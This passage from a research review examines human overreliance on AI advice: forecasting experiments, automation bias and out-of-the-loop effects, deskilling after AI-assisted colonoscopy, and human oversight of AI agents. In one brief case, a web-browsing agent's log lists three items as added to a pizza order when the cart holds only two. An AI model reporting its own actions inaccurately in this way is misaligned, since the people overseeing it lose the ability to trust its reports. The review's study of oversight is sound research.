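That is true, but it is weak evidence of carelessness. An apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms looks odd before anyone knows its price, but a pupil who scores far below what their background suggests may look ordinary on paper. Participants had only the facts the algorithm had, and they never learned how accurate their predictions were. A large error discovered afterwards is therefore a poor test of whether someone should have overridden a forecast. Someone with additional information, such as the pupil's teacher, might have done better.

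### A deliberately poor assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested good and bad advice from a language model. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast six quantities for the end of that year, such as the number of commercial flights in operation. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. A second group could consult the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group could consult a much weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

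When asked directly, the poor assistant overestimated all six quantities by 13% to 471%, while the good one was off by 4% to 55%. The table gives people's errors on a scale that makes the questions comparable.

| Error (lower is better) | Control | Good assistant | Poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average person, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
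| Group's median forecast, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group's median forecast, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Both assistants made individuals more accurate than the control group, and over all six questions the poor one did no worse than the good one. The second result was strongly influenced by one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many people may have given something like Bitcoin's price instead, which is lower by many orders of magnitude, so the poor assistant's tendency to overestimate helped. Without that question, the good assistant was significantly better, but the researchers excluded it only after seeing the data.

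Bad advice probably helped because many people had little idea of the answers. A flight count that is 46% too high is useful to someone who would otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten. The poor assistant's forecast of the dollar-rouble exchange rate was 70% too high, and people who had it did slightly worse than the control group (0.78 compared with 0.67).

The last row of the table suggests a drawback that individual scores don't measure. When people err independently, their mistakes partly cancel out in the group's median, but people who consult the same assistant tend to share its mistakes, which don't cancel out. Without the Bitcoin question, the poor assistant made the average person more accurate but made the group's median forecast worse. With all six questions, it improved both, so the evidence for this drawback also depends on excluding that question.

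The experiment can't show how people would have done without an assistant. It also can't separate the value of a suggested number from the value of a better model, because the control group had neither.

### AI forecasters and skilled people

GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared newer models with people on 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and found that the models beat the general crowd but trailed the experts. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

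The main objection is to the human forecasts used in the comparison. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare forecasts on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* likens this to racing against people who left the track two years ago. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots on Metaculus's own leaderboard. This dispute is about the best human forecasters, and most people who get AI advice are much less accurate than they are.

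People can have access to a better forecaster and still gain little from it. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot in which teams of three discussed real prediction-market questions and each member gave a forecast. On a Brier scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better, people without AI scored 14.7. The four language models, which ranged from a small open model to Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 5.5 on their own. Averaging Ming's results for the 42 people who had a model gives about 13.6, so they gained very little of the improvement they could have had by using the models' forecasts.

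Individual results varied widely around that average. Nine people who reasoned back and forth with the model scored 3.8, while nine who used it to check a guess scored 31.7, worse than the 25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Ming attributes success to traits such as curiosity and intellectual humility. But Ming sorted people by how they used the model afterwards, so their style of use may not have caused the result. The labels are also imprecise. The 24 people described as adopting the model's answer scored 10.4, but copying it faithfully would have given them scores close to the models' own.

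In the formula for the best weight, average squared errors of 14.7 and 5.5 make *a*/*p* about 0.61. A typical participant's own forecast could therefore improve on the AI's only if the correlation between the two forecasts' errors was below about 0.61. The formula also suggests that a superforecaster as accurate as the AI should give the AI's forecast a weight of about one half.

### A suggested forecast compared with information alone

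Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of this contrast in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*. They randomly assigned 547 paid forecasters to see historical data, the same data with a statistical model's forecast, or the data and forecast with the option to adjust the model. The questions ran for eight months in 2019 and covered topics such as oil prices and disease outbreaks.

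The average standardised error was 0.051 with the data alone, 0.039 with the forecast and 0.002 with the adjustable model. These differences are tiny on a scale where the standard deviation is about 1. Benjamin and colleagues report that skilled forecasters did better with machine forecasts than with data alone. Charts and forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions, which may have made the measured effect smaller.

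These averages mix the machine's good and bad forecasts, so they can't show a trade-off. Abeliuk and colleagues separated the two, but in simulations based on the weights they had estimated. Relying more on the machine improved forecasts when it was better than most people and worsened them when it wasn't, and the harm was larger than the benefit. This is the expected pattern, but it partly follows from the arithmetic of averaging two forecasts.

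For language models, the nearest comparison is a side group of 30 people in Ming's pilot who used a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Their results can't be compared with those of people who received forecasts from stronger models, because they came from a separate pool and had only a weak model. They rated the experience at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

The classic contrast therefore remains untested for forecasts from language models. Researchers could test it by having one AI research each question, then showing all participants the evidence but only half of them the AI's forecast. The study would need enough questions to distinguish poor forecasting skill from bad luck.

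## Why single AI-advised judgments may not produce out-of-the-loop effects

In almost all experiments on AI advice, participants judge separate cases, such as an X-ray, a hotel review or next month's oil price. They look at the evidence, answer and move on, and the AI keeps running throughout. In the older research on takeover, by contrast, the automation stopped completely. An AI adviser could therefore cause a lot of overreliance without causing an out-of-the-loop effect.

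### From reliable automation to a poor takeover

In the older explanation, automation works well for a long time, so the operator monitors it less and loses track of a process that keeps changing. Then the automation fails, and the operator has to take over without knowing the current state of the system. In slides for NASA, Wickens links this loss of situation awareness to people's poor response when automation fails.

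The table follows the chain for an operator supervising a life-support system and for a radiologist who gets an AI diagnosis with an X-ray.

| Link in the chain | Life-support operator | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Long reliable operation | The automation works for hours | The AI is right on many X-rays in a row |
| Less monitoring | Checks the gauges less often | Examines each image less closely |
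| Loss of awareness | Doesn't know how conditions have changed | Has missed part of an image that is still on the screen |
| Sudden failure | The automation stops | The AI gives a wrong diagnosis |
| Manual takeover | Must start controlling the system | Was making the decision all along |

Both an operator supervising automation and a person making a single AI-advised judgment can monitor the system less closely than they should, though this probably happens more easily to the operator. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Someone judging one X-ray may have no other task at that moment, although they may in a busy hospital.

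Losing track of a changing process is harder to recover from than looking carelessly at an image. If a valve has been leaking for ten minutes, the operator needs to know how fast the oxygen is falling and what the automation has already tried. The display may no longer show this information. A radiologist who skipped the left lung can go back and look at it. Some medical decisions fall between the two. In the trauma experiment, clinicians heard each child's injuries described only once, in a recording, but they were deciding on treatment throughout and never had to take over from the AI.

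If a diagnostic AI stops working, the radiologist knows it and reads the X-ray alone. A wrong diagnosis is more dangerous because nothing alerts the radiologist to it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish automation bias, which wrong advice triggers, from complacency, which missing advice reveals. Wrong advice on a static case therefore tests automation bias but reveals little about how well people take over from the automation. Many of the students whom Manzey and colleagues trained, for example, followed a false diagnosis although the groups lost very little manual skill.

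### How often the AI is wrong

The chain leading to out-of-the-loop effects starts with a long period of reliable operation, which most laboratory experiments don't provide. The AI in these experiments is often wrong in at least a quarter of cases, while systems in routine use usually make fewer mistakes. If errors occur at random, an AI that is right 75% of the time gives an average of three correct answers before its first mistake, and one that is right 98% of the time gives 49. The students in the life-support experiment saw 18 correct diagnoses before the false one. An AI that is right 75% of the time would get its first 18 answers right only about once in 180 attempts.

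People also judge reliability from the errors they notice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites work by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people thought a model was less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy. An AI that fails only on hard cases may therefore seem more reliable than it is.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 participants choose between uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions, with an aid that gave correct advice on either 65% or 90% of them. People with the 90% aid were faster and more accurate overall. Showing how the aid had calculated its scores stopped people from rejecting too much good advice from the 65% aid, but it did not stop them from accepting wrong advice from the 90% aid.

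This result is evidence against the hope in Wickens's slides that transparency can reduce the harm from failures without reducing the benefits of automation. But even the better aid was unreliable on 12 missions, and participants learned after every mission whether it had been right. Radiologists seldom get feedback that quickly, so they could take much longer to learn that the AI makes mistakes.

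In the best-known test of whether a better AI makes people less careful, Dell'Acqua (*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*) hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help of varying quality. The recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability, and the data came from an international test of adult skills (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). According to Ethan Mollick's account in Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and made worse judgments than recruiters with the weaker AI. Unlike those with the weaker AI, they also did not improve over time.

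In Dell'Acqua's formal model, effort drops because checking a better AI brings less benefit. But less effort alone doesn't explain the worse judgments, because recruiters who copied every recommendation would have been exactly as accurate as the AI. Suppose the better AI was right 85% of the time and the weaker one 75%. To beat people who copied the better AI, recruiters with the weaker one would have needed to be right more than 85% of the time, for example by keeping 95% of its right answers and correcting 60% of its wrong ones, for a total of about 86%. So either the recruiters with the weaker AI outperformed the better AI alone, or the recruiters with the better AI didn't always copy it. If neither group beat the better AI, an employer who cared only about accuracy would do best to let it decide.

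The experiment supports the link between reliability and reduced monitoring in a task made up of separate cases. It doesn't test the rest of the chain, because a résumé doesn't change while a recruiter looks away, and nobody had to take over from the AI.

### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

In a colonoscopy, the doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors who had used such a system performed worse without it.

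Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021, after which it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before its introduction with unaided colonoscopies from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

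| Period | AI during the examination | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained significantly lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the decline seems to have been in less advanced growths.

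Unlike most experiments on AI advice, this study included a period of routine use followed by a test of unaided work. The doctor's view also changes constantly as the camera moves. But the AI was off throughout each unaided examination, so no doctor had to take over from it partway through. The decline could reflect lost skill or a habit of looking less carefully, but not the loss of awareness that makes a sudden takeover difficult.

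It is also uncertain whether the AI caused the decline. Once AI was introduced, the examination date determined which patients got it, but the main comparison is between the periods before and after its introduction, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, and the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could be partly a return to normal after an unusually good period.

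The detection rate in examinations with AI adds to the doubt about deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors had kept their skill and nothing else had changed, their rate with AI should have been about 36.5%. Even if their unaided rate had truly fallen to 22.4%, their rate with AI should have been about 30.5%. The actual rate with AI was 25.3%, which was lower than the rate before the centres had any AI, though this difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain lower detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that deskilling among the doctors in earlier trials made AI look more useful than it is, but that assumes the deskilling is real.

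The researchers also argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have lost their skill in that time. A change in attention is more plausible, and the researchers themselves suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused when working without the AI.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a reply under the same title, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. This needn't harm patients as long as the AI is working, although the 25.3% is no evidence that doctors with AI did better than doctors had before it was introduced. They recommend that doctors practise regularly with the AI switched off and that their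 performance be checked separately with and without it.

In another reply, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less when AI was on. They suspect that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching. Budzyń and two colleagues answer that they designed their study to generate hypotheses and that only rigorous trials can settle the matter. An editorial on a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* and calls the results a reassuring signal.

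### Experiments that take the AI away

Randomised experiments can remove the doubts about workload and patients, but so far they have used simpler tasks and much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people a chatbot for a series of fraction problems and removed it without warning for the last three, while a control group worked alone throughout.

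In the first experiment, people who had lost access to the chatbot solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the chatbot could meet that threshold by copying its answers. As a result, the exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which probably left more weak solvers in the AI group.

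A test taken before anyone got the chatbot determined who was included in the second experiment. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% compared with 77%) but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The 61% of chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the randomly assigned groups.

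These experiments include the sudden failure that most studies of AI advice leave out. But each fraction problem is new and shown in full on the screen, so participants have no changing situation to lose track of. The control group had also just solved 11 or 12 problems without help. Much of the gap may therefore come from practice the AI group missed, as in the nutrition experiments, rather than skill it lost. The increase in skipping in the first experiment suggests that motivation matters too, especially since participants earned nothing extra for right answers.

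In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could request AI help. People used the AI more when the cost of a request was lower. Those who had used it did worse after it was removed, and their results with the AI overstated how well they would do alone. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so the researchers estimated each person's initial ability separately. The finding supports van de Sande and colleagues' advice to measure performance both with and without AI, because a hospital that tracked only aided accuracy would not notice a decline in unaided skill.

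### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program that plans a task and carries out many steps by itself, such as writing software or ordering groceries. Supervising an agent is closer to the life-support operator's task than a radiologist's use of an AI diagnosis is, because files and shopping carts change while the agent works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must track an agent's goals, plan, past actions and current activity to approve its actions, and that current interfaces are not designed to support this. These demands closely match the older definition of situation awareness.

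People also have a reason to stop watching an agent while it works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company ran three tasks at once with a web-browsing agent. Most wanted to leave the agent working, do something else and come back later, which creates the competition for attention that leads to complacency. One said that people stop paying attention while the agent works and then wonder, "what actually happened?"

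The results were often wrong even though participants could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. Ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes failed. In one attempt to order a pizza, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two. An operator who relies on such a log has lost track of the real situation, much as one who relies on a broken gauge has.

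Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but it did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the display that the agent was right.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that automatic checks caught, and in two it had a silent error that the checks missed. People fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 attempts. In 79% of the attempts where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

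Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the error, so a keystroke log would have made the more careful people look less active.

People seemed more alert after a visible error, but only briefly. They fixed 50% of the silent errors that came straight after a visible one, but only 9% when a correct task came in between. If vigilance fades once things go well again, that could explain a drop to about 39%, the share of silent errors people fixed before the visible one in the same set of three tasks, but not a drop to 9%. Chance probably explains part of the drop, since the 9% is one success in 11 tasks. People also improved from 28% in the first set to 51% in the second,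 after learning how their first three solutions had turned out.

In the coding experiment, the agent stopped before people checked its work, and the code stayed on the screen. Missing a silent error there is more like accepting a wrong diagnosis than mishandling a takeover from automation. Two thirds of the tasks also began with faulty code, so errors were common. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes empirical research on oversight more broadly for relying mostly on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

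Many deployed agents also return control to people often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems. Of these, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents that run for hours would resemble the older experiments more closely, especially if they stop halfway and a person has to finish the task.

### The case for a single kind of failure

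Some of the older research suggests that out-of-the-loop effects don't require a changing process. Endsley and Kiris found that participants decided more slowly after losing an expert system, and thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive information processing. A radiologist who reads the AI's diagnosis and then glances at the image is also processing information passively. On this view, the radiologist is out of the loop for two minutes instead of two hours, and following a wrong diagnosis is equivalent to a poor takeover.

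The evidence on reduced searching supports this view. Doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on, recruiters spent less time on each résumé when the AI was better, and online fact-checkers spent less time when the AI was certain. The proposed remedies are also similar. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, and designers make much the same case for having doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

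But failures with the same cause can differ in what it takes to recover from them. If the radiologist is told that the AI is unreliable today, she can examine the image again and should do about as well as if there had never been an AI. A life-support operator given the same warning still wouldn't know what happened during the last ten minutes. The disagreement is about whether people can fully recover when the evidence is still in front of them. They might not, because a wrong answer they have seen might still influence them, and long use of an AI might have weakened their ability to search.

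An experiment could test this with simulated intensive-care patients. One version would show a patient's complete record on one screen, while the other would show the same readings as they arrived, with older ones disappearing. Some participants would get recommendations from an AI, and others would get only information it had organised. The AI would be right for several sessions, then either give wrong advice or stop without warning partway through a case. Other participants would handle every case without the AI, with the same amount of practice and time.

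If out-of-the-loop effects depend on losing track of a changing process, stopping the AI should do much more harm when old readings disappear than when the full record stays on screen. Wrong advice should do harm in both cases. If passive processing is enough to cause these effects, people should also do poorly after the AI stops when they have the full record and time to reread it. Comparing an AI that makes recommendations with one that only provides information would show whether the harm from stopping the AI or from wrong advice grows with the degree of automation.

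The main difficulty is that such an experiment needs many people, because a first failure can surprise each person only once. Detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 20% to 40% takes about 80 people per group. Combining two displays, two kinds of help and two kinds of failure gives eight groups. Adding an unaided group for each display makes ten, or about 800 people. Recruiting that many doctors would be hard, so researchers would probably have to start with trained students, as Manzey and colleagues did.
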